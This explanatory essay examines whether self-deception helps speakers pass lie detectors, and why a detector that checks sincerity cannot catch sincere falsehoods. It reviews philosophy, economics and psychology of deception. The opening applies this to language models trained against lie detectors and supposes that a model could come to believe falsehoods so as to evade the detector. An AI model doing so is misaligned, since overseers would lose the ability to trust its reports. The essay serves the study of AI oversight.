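# Self-deception as a response to lie detection

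## What a lie detector compares, and what it cannot see

Self-deception means adopting or keeping a belief because it is useful or welcome, despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. People with false beliefs tend to make bad decisions, but one explanation for self-deception is that it helps people mislead others without being caught. People watch each other for signs that a speaker doesn't believe what they are saying, and a liar who shows those signs can lose a sale or a friendship. A speaker who has come to believe a false claim doesn't show them, and so can make the claim with less risk of being caught. Researchers still dispute whether people deceive themselves for this reason. The same possibility now arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers can use a lie detector as part of a model's training.

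A claim involves three things: how the world is, what the speaker believes about it, and what the speaker says. The belief can differ from the world, which is a failure of accuracy, and the statement can differ from the belief, which is a failure of sincerity. Either failure can occur without the other. The philosopher Bernard Williams treated Accuracy and Sincerity as the two virtues of truthfulness, according to the review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

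Lie detectors test for sincerity. The polygraph, the best-known instrument, records blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then compares the responses to questions about the disputed events with the responses to control questions, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?", to which almost anyone who answered no would be lying. The recordings do not directly show whether the disputed events took place.

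*True lies* (Langleben, Dattilio and Guthei, 2006) describes a malpractice suit in which a former patient accused her psychiatrist of sexually abusing her during treatment. The psychiatrist denied it. Lawyers on both sides asked for polygraph examinations, although the local courts did not admit them as evidence. Both women passed, and the parties settled for an undisclosed sum. Langleben and colleagues think it most likely that the patient had a delusion, so that each woman was telling the truth as she saw it. They had no independent proof, and the polygraph is unreliable enough that one of the women may have lied and still passed. But if Langleben and colleagues are right, the polygraph made no mistake, because it tested for sincerity and both women were sincere. A delusion is not the same as self-deception, but how a false belief came about should not affect the polygraph result.

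### Lies, sincere falsehoods and deception

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false but presents as true. A sincere falsehood is a false statement that the speaker believes. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives two examples. If George believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and says so, he is not lying, even if there are no weapons. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true.

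Economists study such cases with the sender-receiver game, in which a sender who knows something speaks to a receiver, who then acts. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a very simple version. The sender privately sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and the receiver either believes the report or does not. The receiver wins by ending up right about the coin; otherwise the sender wins.

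There is a puzzle in calling anything in such a game a lie. In the bare mathematics a signal means only what it leads the receiver to expect, as the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* points out. If someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time, a child could fairly conclude that "dog" means "probably a dog, possibly a tree", and then nobody has lied. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gets round this by assuming that players share a language. Each message has an accepted meaning of the form "the true state is one of these", whether or not anyone uses it that way. A message is a lie if the true state is not among those it names. It is true if the state is among them, and the whole truth if it names that state alone. The definition makes no mention of the listener. It does not require an intention to deceive either, which the traditional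 philosophical definition does, and one odd result, which Sobel accepts, is that ironic remarks usually count as lies. (The words "as if it were true" keep them out of the definition above.)

In ordinary usage, too, whether a statement counts as a lie seems to depend mainly on what the speaker believes. Sobel cites an experiment by the linguists Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight short stories covering every combination of three features: whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The four stories most often labelled as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement false.

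Deception, unlike lying, does depend on the listener. Sobel compares the belief that a message produces with the beliefs that the sender's other possible messages would have produced. A message m is deceptive if some other message n would have left the receiver closer to the truth, in this sense:

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ

Here μ(· | m) is the set of probabilities the receiver assigns to the possible states after hearing m, and ρ is some belief that gives the true state zero probability. The number p is at least 0 and less than 1, and the receiver must give the true state some probability after hearing n. In effect, m mixes the belief that n would have produced with a wholly false one. Suppose a car has a faulty gearbox. If the seller admitted it, the buyer would be certain of the fault. Instead the seller says "it runs fine", and the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault.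 That belief is one part certainty of the fault to four parts certainty that there is none, so p is 0.2 and the remark is deceptive. The buyer's earlier belief does not affect whether the remark is deceptive, so a half-truth that improves on the buyer's first guess can still deceive if the seller could have said more.

Lying and deceiving can each occur without the other. If readers expect exaggeration in letters of recommendation and discount it correctly, the lies in the letters deceive no one. Deceiving without lying is more common and more useful. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is Bill Clinton's answer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, which was accurate in the present tense because the relationship had ended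 months before.

The sender in Sobel's basic model knows the true state, so a statement is false exactly when the sender believes it is false, which rules out sincere falsehoods. Sobel suggests extensions that allow them, judging a message against what the sender observed and taking the sender's point of view where the two players' beliefs differ. By that standard, someone who utters a sincere falsehood neither lies nor deceives, even though the listener ends up with a false belief. Many philosophers similarly reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent.

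### A car with a hidden fault

A mismatch detector is any person, instrument or program that tries to flag a difference between what a speaker believes and what the speaker says, without checking the claim against the world. Suppose the buyer of the car has a perfect one, which flags every such difference and never gives a false alarm. The buyer asks about the gearbox and takes an unflagged answer as true and a flagged answer as false. The table gives every combination of the gearbox's actual condition, the seller's belief and the seller's answer. It also gives the result of a fact check, which compares the answer with the gearbox itself.

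| Gearbox | Seller believes | Seller says | Mismatch detector | Fact check | Buyer with the mismatch detector concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | "Faulty" | No flag | Pass | Faulty (correct) |
| Faulty | Faulty | "Sound" | Flag | Fail | Faulty (correct) |
| Faulty | Sound | "Sound" | No flag | Fail | Sound (misled) |
| Faulty | Sound | "Faulty" | Flag | Pass | Sound (misled) |
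| Sound | Sound | "Sound" | No flag | Pass | Sound (correct) |
| Sound | Sound | "Faulty" | Flag | Fail | Sound (correct) |
| Sound | Faulty | "Sound" | Flag | Pass | Faulty (misled) |
| Sound | Faulty | "Faulty" | No flag | Fail | Faulty (misled) |

In every row the buyer ends up believing whatever the seller believes, which is the most a perfect mismatch detector can achieve on a yes-or-no question. It fully protects the buyer from a seller who knows about the fault and denies it, but gives no protection from a seller who is mistaken. The previous owner may have forged the service record, or the seller may have heard a grinding noise for months and decided it was the road. Either way, the seller sincerely says "sound", the detector does not fire, and the buyer buys a car with a bad gearbox.

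A lie can turn out to be true, as it does in two of the rows, although such cases look contrived. For example, a seller who has decided to keep the car for a cousin might invent a gearbox fault to put the buyer off, and the gearbox might happen to be faulty. The detector correctly flags the lie, and the buyer wrongly concludes that the gearbox is sound. A more careful buyer would treat the flag as evidence about what the seller believes and have a mechanic check the gearbox.

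The table covers only direct answers. A seller who knows about the fault could instead say, "I drove it to the coast and back last weekend without any trouble." If that is true, the seller believes it, so a mismatch detector has nothing to flag, and the sentence also passes a fact check. The seller could also avoid mentioning the gearbox, which leaves no report to compare. In the sender-receiver experiment in *Deceptive Communication*, senders preferred evasion to direct lying, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. Rogers and colleagues recount an earlier negotiation experiment over a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who did not ask a direct question never learned of the fault. Sellers who were asked directly were far more likely to admit it, though some of them lied.

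A fact check catches the sincere falsehood that a mismatch detector misses, but someone must have access to the facts. In a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász, which Sobel discusses, the receiver can pay for an audit that reveals the true state. A car buyer, for example, could pay a mechanic to take the gearbox apart, which would also expose the seller who talked about the coast. For many claims no such audit exists, or it costs more than the answer is worth. Mismatch detectors are attractive in exactly those cases, where the speaker is the only source and nobody else can tell that a sincere speaker is wrong.

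### What an unflagged claim is worth

Real detectors miss some lies. The detection probability is the chance that a detector flags a lie, and it is measured by the true positive rate, the share of actual lies flagged. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds an imperfect detector to the sender-receiver game. The detector gives the receiver a yes-or-no signal alongside the message, and the paper calls its true positive rate "power". This rate means little without also considering false alarms, since a detector that flagged every statement would score 100%.

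Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, analyse a game in which the detector flags each lie with probability q and never flags a true statement. Suppose a share μ of all cars are sound, and every seller says "sound" whatever the truth. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unflagged claim is true is

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − q)).

Suppose 50 of 100 cars are faulty and every seller claims to have a sound one. Without a detector, the chance that a claim is true is 50%. If q is 0.8, the detector catches 40 of the 50 liars. Of the 60 unflagged claims, 50 are true, so the chance rises to 83%. Every unflagged seller gains from this, including the ten liars the detector missed.

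If ten of the fifty sellers with faulty cars instead believe their cars are sound, a perfect detector flags only the other forty, who are lying. Of the sixty unflagged claims, ten are false, so 83% are true, as before. A better detector would have raised the earlier figure but cannot raise this one, because the sellers making the remaining false claims believe them. Those ten sellers are better off than they would be without a detector, since buyers now have good reason to trust anyone it does not flag.

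Min and Ederer's model has no such sellers. They define a lie as a message that differs from the true state, and the sender knows the state, so lie detection and fact-checking are equivalent. Their examples range from journalists' fact-checks to inspections of goods before sale. When the sender commits in advance to a policy for what to say in each state, a higher detection probability surprisingly leads to more lying. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) models a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's and finds that even a detection probability below one half can make a fully honest outcome possible. The two results suggest opposite effects of detection on honesty, but in both games the sender's belief stays fixed while the report changes.

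Sobel explicitly makes the same assumption, that a sender cannot distort her own information to change what she currently believes. But he allows for treating the receiver as a later version of the sender, so that a person today can deceive the person they will be tomorrow. If people can do something like that, a speaker facing a good lie detector could change her belief instead of her report, an option these games leave out.

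## What self-deception is, and whether the truth is kept somewhere

A speaker who wanted to change her own belief to pass a lie detector would have to be both deceiver and victim. When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim doesn't. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) describes two puzzles that arise when they are the same person. If a deceiver must know the truth, a seller who deceives herself about a gearbox has to believe both that it is faulty and that it is sound. Philosophers call this the static puzzle. The dynamic puzzle is how she could get into that state, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it and she planned this one herself.

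A long enough delay avoids both puzzles. Mele imagines a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class today, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. He never holds both beliefs at once, and by the time the trick works he has forgotten it. But ordinary self-deceivers don't seem to do anything like this. The standard example is a husband who goes on trusting his wife despite strong evidence of an affair. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) describes a businesswoman who insists that things are picking up, and even takes out a loan, while her company shows signs of failing.

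If the businesswoman still knows the truth unconsciously, a sensitive enough lie detector might find that knowledge, but there is nothing to find if she never took in the evidence.

### Accounts on which the truth survives

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs, and argued that the mind can keep them apart. A seller can believe that the gearbox is faulty and also believe that it is sound, without believing the single claim that it is both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson compared such a mind to a brain with a "perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy", but denied that it contained two agents. David Pears sometimes treated part of the divided mind as something like an agent. In Davidson's account, the unwelcome belief must persist because it gives the person a reason to look for grounds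 to believe the opposite.

The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim turned this idea into four criteria. A self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. To test for this, they played participants recordings of voices, including each participant's own, and asked whose voice each was. Some people failed to recognise their own voice, but their skin conductance, which polygraphs record, jumped as it normally does when people recognise themselves.

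The biologist Robert Trivers considers these experiments important. He thinks the mind tends to store true information unconsciously and false information consciously, because other people see what the conscious mind produces first. He believes this evolved to make deception harder to detect. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers notes that the errors in the voice experiments also varied with people's moods. People whom Gur and Sackeim had made to feel bad about themselves began to deny their own voices, and people whom they had made to feel better began to claim other people's. As an example from his own life, Trivers reports that for at least forty years he has pocketed other people's pens, matches and lighters without noticing, and finds out only when his pockets fill up.

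Mele doubts that the skin responses show belief at all. The body may react to a voice at a lower threshold than recognition requires. Another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the responses may show only that a voice is familiar. Mele also points out a problem for Trivers. If people deceive themselves to hide the signs of lying, they would be safer with no true belief at all, because an unconscious one might produce those signs.

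*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a more tightly controlled case. After a stroke, a patient seemed unaware of anything on his left. When asked whether a target was present, he said no much faster if there was one on his left than if there was none. Apparently he had detected the target and knew there was no point in searching elsewhere. This is good evidence that someone can register a fact and sincerely deny it, but the patient had a brain injury, and it is not obvious that he wanted the targets to be absent.

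### How a belief can bend without a hidden one

Mele's own account, which philosophers call deflationary, does not require the hidden belief. On this account, a person deceives herself if she acquires a false belief because a desire biased her treatment of the evidence, and the evidence she has favours the opposite. She need not intend to deceive herself or ever know the truth. Mele thinks familiar quirks of reasoning can explain how the desire biases her.

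Selective search is one way people deceive themselves. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, imagines a campaign worker who has heard that her candidate is sexist and hopes that he isn't. She searches his voting record for signs of good conduct and asks her colleagues in the campaign office about him. She may find obscure evidence in his favour while missing obvious evidence against him.

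She can also stop searching too early. Mele borrows from psychologists the idea of a confidence threshold, the level of confidence at which a person accepts a conclusion and stops testing it. The threshold is lower for conclusions that would do her little harm if wrong. Suppose a seller starts with no idea whether her gearbox is faulty, and consults mechanics who are each independently right 70% of the time. She will accept "sound" once she is 70% sure, but "faulty" only once she is 95% sure. By Bayes' rule, she accepts "sound" as soon as those opinions outnumber the "faulty" ones by one, but accepts "faulty" only when those opinions are ahead by four. If the gearbox is faulty, she will still conclude that it is sound 42% of the time. If she required a lead of four in either direction, the figure would be about 3%.

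This seller never misreads an opinion, and when she stops searching, 70% is the right confidence for someone with her information. She makes a mistake if she then treats the question as settled. The evidence she holds favours her belief, so strictly she doesn't meet Mele's last condition. He still calls such people self-deceived if their own biased search made the evidence look that way.

Biased interpretation distorts evidence a person already has. Mele's example is Rex, an academic who reads the referees' reports on his rejected article and decides that the referees misunderstood him. A few days later he rereads everything more calmly and sees that the referees were right. In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women and men read an article claiming that caffeine gave women a disease linked to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the evidence less convincing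 than women who consumed little. The men, whom the article didn't threaten, showed no such pattern. When the article described a milder danger, the difference among the women disappeared.

People can misread their own record in the same way. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015), some participants had access to the answers on a first test. They then predicted higher scores than they achieved on a second test, even though they could check that it came without answers. They overpredicted again on the third test, but on the fourth the gap between predicted and actual scores was no longer significant.

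Self-deception can also work through memory. Mele imagines a girl whose father has died and who wants to have been his favourite. She lingers over photographs of the two of them and avoids those that show him with her brothers, and in time she believes she was his favourite. She chooses the photographs because some memories are pleasant and others hurt, without planning to mislead herself. The experiments in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (2019) suggest that self-deception also impairs memories that come to mind on their own, and that this lightens the mental load.

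Finally, a person can avoid seeing the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes a student who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher and leaves an email headed "your class performance" unopened. This is called strategic ignorance when people do it on purpose because not knowing is more useful to them than knowing.

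Critics object that wanting something to be true doesn't always lead people to believe it. The encyclopedia article *Self-Deception* gives the philosopher William Talbott's example of a driver who hears strange noises from the brakes on a steep mountain road. He badly wants the brakes to be fine, but is unlikely to persuade himself that they are. Talbott concludes that people intend to bias their thinking in some cases and not in others. Mele's thresholds seem to explain the brake example, since a mistake there could be fatal. José Luis Bermúdez replies that a low threshold doesn't always produce self-deception either. That is true, but appealing to an unconscious intention leaves a similar gap, because we would still need to explain why a person forms the intention in one case and not in another.

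### Statements as evidence to oneself

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think Mele's account leaves out how touchy self-deceivers are. They recall a doctoral student who announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. She had little to show for about six years of work, and when a friend said she would never finish, she threw her drink in his face. Someone with a merely biased belief would have had no reason to be so upset.

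Their explanation distinguishes deep belief, which drives what a person does and says, from stated belief and from experienced belief, which is what she feels to be true after speaking. She can't inspect her deep belief directly, so she infers it from her own behaviour, including her own words. Her statements then become evidence to her, and she has a reason to make encouraging ones. In the basic version of the model, the value of choosing an action x is

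V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x).

Here θ° is the true value of a trait that she cares about but can't observe, and u is the ordinary payoff from the action. The sum runs over the values θ that the trait might have. For each one, v(θ) is how good or bad she would feel if she learned that θ was the true value, and p(θ | x) is the probability she gives it after seeing herself do x. The number λ is the weight she puts on good news about herself.

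The model comes from an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky. People held an arm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. Some were then told, falsely, that a healthy heart increases tolerance to cold after exercise, and others that it decreases tolerance. After a minute on an exercise bike they repeated the test, and most people's tolerance shifted in the direction that supposedly indicated a healthy heart. Most also denied trying to change their result. Mele accepts that they tried, but sees no need to suppose that they believed, at any level, that they were trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec answer that whatever shifted the result must have registered both the natural tolerance and the faked one, which is more than a bias in interpreting evidence.

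In the model, a person who takes her own words at face value comes to believe them, while one who knows her own motives discounts them but may go on saying them. For example, saying "I will finish on schedule" reassures the second person very little, but saying "I won't finish" would thoroughly convince her that she won't, so she keeps repeating the optimistic version as a kind of ritual.

To test this, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned two cents. In a second round, the students guessed the sex of each character before it appeared and then classified it again, earning two cents for each correct guess or classification. A further $40 went to the top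 three performers, judged on classification in one group and on guessing in the other. Nobody learned their score until the end. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. The second choice could not make the guess correct, and it risked losing the two cents for classification.

Students changed their original classification to match the guess more often than they changed it away from the guess. When the bonus rewarded classification, they changed it to match in 18.3% of trials and away in 11.7%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. When the bonus rewarded guessing, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%, a gap of 14.8 points. The 30 most biased students were the most accurate group in the first round, at 66.2%, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second.

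Students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses gained the most confidence from confirming one. The most biased group confirmed 76%, an implausibly high rate for blind guesses, and gained no confidence from it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take this to mean that moderately biased students believed their answers and heavily biased ones gave them as a ritual. The model can produce that behaviour. Suppose a student who always confirms her guesses has guessed "male" and the character looks unmistakably female. If she calls it male, she loses c, the value of a correct classification, and her chance of having guessed right stays at 50%. If she calls it female, that chance falls to zero. If a correct guess is worth a, she will confirm whenever λ × a × 0.5 exceeds c, even though her answer doesn't convince her or anyone else.

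The evidence for the incentive effect is fairly strong, but the evidence for the split into believers and ritualists is weaker. The experiment didn't measure awareness directly, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec couldn't rule out that the guesses changed how some characters looked to the students. The students also had no one to persuade, so a need to hide a lie from a listener can't easily explain what they did.

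### Four hard cases

Suppose someone selling a car paid for a safety inspection but has left the report unopened in a drawer for a month. If she believes the car is sound and thinks she has good grounds, she is deceiving herself, since she could easily have read the report. A mismatch detector should not flag her when she says "it's sound". If she would readily admit that she keeps the report closed to protect her belief, the philosopher Richard Holton would call her wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because she is not mistaken about herself. The detector should still not flag her as long as she believes what she says. If she has no idea about the car's condition, she is claiming more than she believes when she says "it's sound", and the detector should flag her. The buyer would do better to ask whether there is a report she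 hasn't read, because she knows the answer to that question.

A witness remembers a blue car leaving the scene, but the car was red. If he had no reason to prefer blue, this is an honest error. If his memory changed because he wanted a particular driver convicted, it is self-deception. In both cases he believes what he says, so the lie detector should not flag his statement.

An actor playing Hamlet says that his uncle murdered his father. He doesn't believe this, so a detector that only compares what people say with what they believe should flag it. But he isn't lying, because he doesn't present the line as true, and he isn't deceiving himself. Whoever interprets the result has to know that he is acting. Some philosophers, including Tamar Gendler, think that self-deceivers similarly pretend that something is true rather than believe it. On that view, the detector should flag them too.

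In the last case, a seller says she is 95% sure that the gearbox is sound, but her evidence supports only 70%. If she knows that her confidence is only 70%, she is lying about it, without any self-deception. The lie matters to the buyer because it lowers the apparent risk of a fault from 30% to 5%. A detector that checks only whether she thinks the gearbox is sound will miss the lie, because she does think so, but one that measures degrees of belief should catch it. If she has talked herself up to 95%, she is deceiving herself, and what she says matches what she believes. With self-signalling, though, her deep belief might be 70% while she feels 95% sure, and whether a detector should fire then depends on which of the two it measures.

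### What a deeper detector could find

A detector that reached below conscious belief would be most useful if Davidson, Gur and Sackeim, or Trivers were right. It could also catch people on the view Schechter defends in *The Evidence in Self-Deception* for cases of strong inner tension. On that view, the self-deceiver believes the truth but sincerely asserts the opposite, because she is committed to believing what she asserts. Such a detector would flag people who don't realize they are saying anything false, so a flag would no longer be good evidence of a lie.

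Some physiological evidence suggests that traces of the truth can remain, but it is hard to interpret. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) reports that when people were uncertain how well they had performed, their claims came with skin responses like those seen in deception. According to the study, the participants may have been telling a partial lie or may have deceived themselves before deceiving anyone else. Skin conductance alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would show that a detector can pick up traces of the truth in someone who sincerely believes a false claim.

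If Mele is right, a deeper detector may still find something, but often only a suspicion. In 2012 he added to his list of sufficient conditions for self-deception that the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance of being wrong. The seller with the unopened report may well have such a doubt, and a detector of degrees of belief might pick it up. It could not reveal what the report contains, because she has never read it. Mele also doesn't think that every self-deceiver has doubts. Rex may have felt none when he decided that the referees had misunderstood him, and an editor would have had to read the article to find out whether he was right.

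## The argument that detectable lying favours self-deception

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Robert Trivers suggested why people might have evolved to deceive themselves. He reasoned that if animals often deceive each other, natural selection should favour those that can spot deception. That should in turn favour some self-deception, because a deceiver who is unaware of certain facts and motives can't give them away. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes this as a novel explanation for self-serving biases, such as people's belief that they are smarter and better looking than their friends.

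Trivers came to the problem partly through Freud. He told Gareth Cook in *The Hidden Logic of Deception* that he heard a lot about denial and repression in his early twenties, when he was training as a biologist and a close friend was training as a psychoanalyst. Some of it sounded loony to him, but he took denial seriously. He couldn't see why selection would produce such good sense organs and then distort what reached the conscious mind. He concluded that deception works only while nobody detects it, so a distortion that makes it easier to deceive others could be worth having.

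The idea relies on an arms race between deception and the ability to spot it. Selection improves both because deceivers gain and their victims lose, as Trivers explains in Edge's *Deceit and Self-Deception*. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares people to "walking lie detectors" and concludes that a liar does best by coming to believe her own lies. By 2000 Trivers thought that self-deception might also have sources unrelated to fooling other people, such as the internalised voices of parents or conflict between the genes inherited from each parent.

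The fullest version appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles together with commentaries by other researchers. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers argue that self-deception evolved because it spares deceivers the cues that go with conscious deception. Their case needs five premises:

1. Deceiving other people often pays.
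2. Conscious lying produces cues, or costs mental effort.
3. Listeners can use the cues to catch liars.
4. A speaker who believes the false claim doesn't produce the cues.
5. The gain from believing the claim exceeds the cost of being wrong about it.

If lying is tiring enough, self-deception could benefit the speaker even when listeners notice nothing, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on the third premise. But an arms race between liars and listeners does require that premise.

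### Whether deception pays, and whether lying shows

People behave as if deception benefits them. In an experiment Trivers described to Cook, an adult put something in a box behind a child, told the child not to peek and left the room. Most children peeked, and most of those who peeked denied it. The brightest children lied every time, and the slowest lied about 65% of the time.

On the other hand, people spend much of their lives among family, neighbours and colleagues, and these people remember who misled them. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) stress that groups need honest communication to form lasting bonds and reach shared goals. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who doubts Trivers's theory, told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. But the first premise only requires that deception sometimes benefit the deceiver. Someone who is honest about nearly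 everything can still gain from a falsehood about why she left her last job.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. Von Hippel and Trivers point to signs of nervousness, of the effort to hide it, and of the mental load of keeping a true story and a false one apart. Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues in *Cues to Deception* (2003). Liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming than truth-tellers, and their stories were less compelling, but many behaviours had little or no link to lying. In the theory's favour, the cues were stronger when liars were motivated to succeed and when lying about something they had done wrong.

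There is better evidence that lying takes effort. In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies that timed people's answers on a computer, and found that lies took longer than truths by about one standard deviation. But giving a short answer on a computer is very different from making a sales pitch, and a seller who has told six buyers the same lie about her car's gearbox may no longer find it tiring.

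### How well people catch liars

The most serious problem for the theory is that visible cues endanger a liar only if listeners can read them, and people are poor at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

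As a mismatch detector, the average listener therefore has a true positive rate of 47% (lies disbelieved) and a false alarm rate of 39% (honest statements disbelieved). If a speaker who believes a false claim seems exactly like someone telling the truth, self-deception lowers the chance that a listener disbelieves her from 47% to 39%. Natural selection can act on small advantages, so eight percentage points could matter over many generations. But even modest harm from the false belief could outweigh this benefit. A seller who makes an extra $1,000 if the buyer believes her would gain $80 on average by deceiving herself, and a breakdown on the way to the sale could easily cost her more than that.

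The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the poor results with his truth-default theory. People normally assume that what they hear is honest, either because deceit doesn't occur to them or because they lack enough evidence of it. Levine considers this useful because most statements are honest. If nine statements in ten were true, listeners who judged as Bond and DePaulo's did would be right about 60% of the time, while those who believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

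Other researchers deny that people have such a default. On their account, known as ALIED (for "adaptive lie detector"), listeners who get no useful clues from the speaker rely on what they know about the setting, so they may tend towards disbelief where lying is common. On either account, someone who tells a plausible lie in an ordinary setting faces little scrutiny and has little need to deceive herself first.

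Levine also suggests that a few liars are transparent while most give away almost nothing. Suppose that one liar in eight gives herself away completely, and that listeners believe 61% of everyone else, honest or not. Listeners would then catch about 47% of lies, the rate Bond and DePaulo found. Self-deception would be useless to seven liars in eight, but it would cut the eighth's chance of being disbelieved from 100% to 39%. If this is roughly right, we should expect self-deception mostly from people who lie badly, whereas von Hippel and Trivers offer it as a theory about people in general.

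### Whether the laboratory makes lying look too easy

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the experiments underestimate how often liars get caught. In most of them, strangers judge strangers, liars lose little if caught, and the judges can't ask questions. These are fair complaints, but correcting for them helps the theory less than one might expect.

The best evidence that high stakes make lies easier to detect comes from real police interviews. In *Detecting True Lies* (2004), Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull showed 99 police officers clips of suspects whose statements other evidence had shown to be true or false. The officers were right about 65% of the time. That is clearly better than 54%, but no civilians watched the same clips, so it is hard to say whether the stakes or the officers' experience made the difference. High stakes also affect honest people. Bond and DePaulo found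 that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. An honest seller who is desperate for the money may look shifty too, and believing her own claim wouldn't prevent it.

*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), a later analysis by Maria Hartwig and Bond, found that a statistical combination of cues could identify lies with nearly 70% accuracy, and that this changed little with the liars' motivation. Their earlier work suggests that listeners mostly rely on sensible cues and that the cues themselves are weak. This is a difficulty for von Hippel and Trivers's argument, because better listeners would then not catch many more liars unless they could also get liars to behave differently.

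Questioning is one way to do that, but ordinary questioning doesn't seem to help much. It makes listeners more inclined to believe the speaker, with little or no gain in accuracy, which researchers call the probing effect. Experts can do far better. In experiments that Levine and colleagues published in 2014, experienced interrogators questioned students who had been given a chance to cheat in a trivia game. Five experts judged 89 students and were right about 98% of the time. They relied on drawing out informative answers and confessions rather than watching for nerves. A student who had convinced herself that she hadn't cheated would have had nothing to confess, so this result gives the theory some support, though few people face such skilled interrogators.

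Familiarity can make a lie easier or harder to detect. A friend knows how the speaker normally behaves and may notice a change, but friends also trust each other more. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who coined the term "truth bias", had seen it in dating partners.

A bigger difficulty is that people rarely catch lies from behaviour alone. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days or weeks later. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. The true share could be higher, because people may forget hunches they never confirmed. But if the main danger to a liar is that other people or physical evidence will reveal the facts, believing the lie gives no protection. Some researchers add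 that when friends and gossip reliably supply proof, there is little evolutionary pressure to become good at reading faces. Without that pressure, liars would have much less need to

evolve better ways of hiding their lies, as Trivers's arms race requires.

ten Brinke and colleagues defend the arms race in a different way. They argue that evolution should have given people a capacity to detect lies, but that showing distrust has social costs. The information therefore reaches conscious judgement only when missing a lie would cost more than showing distrust. Laboratory judges, who lose nothing by missing a lie, would then look worse at detection than they are. This would help von Hippel and Trivers, since a listener who senses something wrong might quietly avoid the speaker without ever accusing her. The evidence for hidden detection is disputed, though. Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg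 reanalysed earlier experiments by ten Brinke's team in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2015), and found that the judges' indirect reactions didn't separate liars from truth-tellers with any useful accuracy.

Liars probably face more risk outside the laboratory than the 54% figure suggests, especially from a skilled questioner with a reason to be suspicious. That risk could favour self-deception in a serious dispute or a close bargain, but it seems less likely to account for all the small, everyday self-flattery that the theory is meant to explain.

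### What a speaker gains by believing the claim

Even if listeners were good at reading cues, the argument would still require that believing the lie removes them. Mele worries that an unconscious true belief might produce cues of its own. This worry applies directly to von Hippel and Trivers, who think that self-deception works by separating mental processes, for instance conscious from unconscious memories, or controlled from automatic processes. Pinker argues that because the truth is useful, the mind should register it somewhere, separate from the parts that deal with other people. But the truth is only useful if it affects what a person does. A seller who avoids steep hills because of her hidden knowledge of the gearbox may give herself away to a buyer who asks for a test drive.

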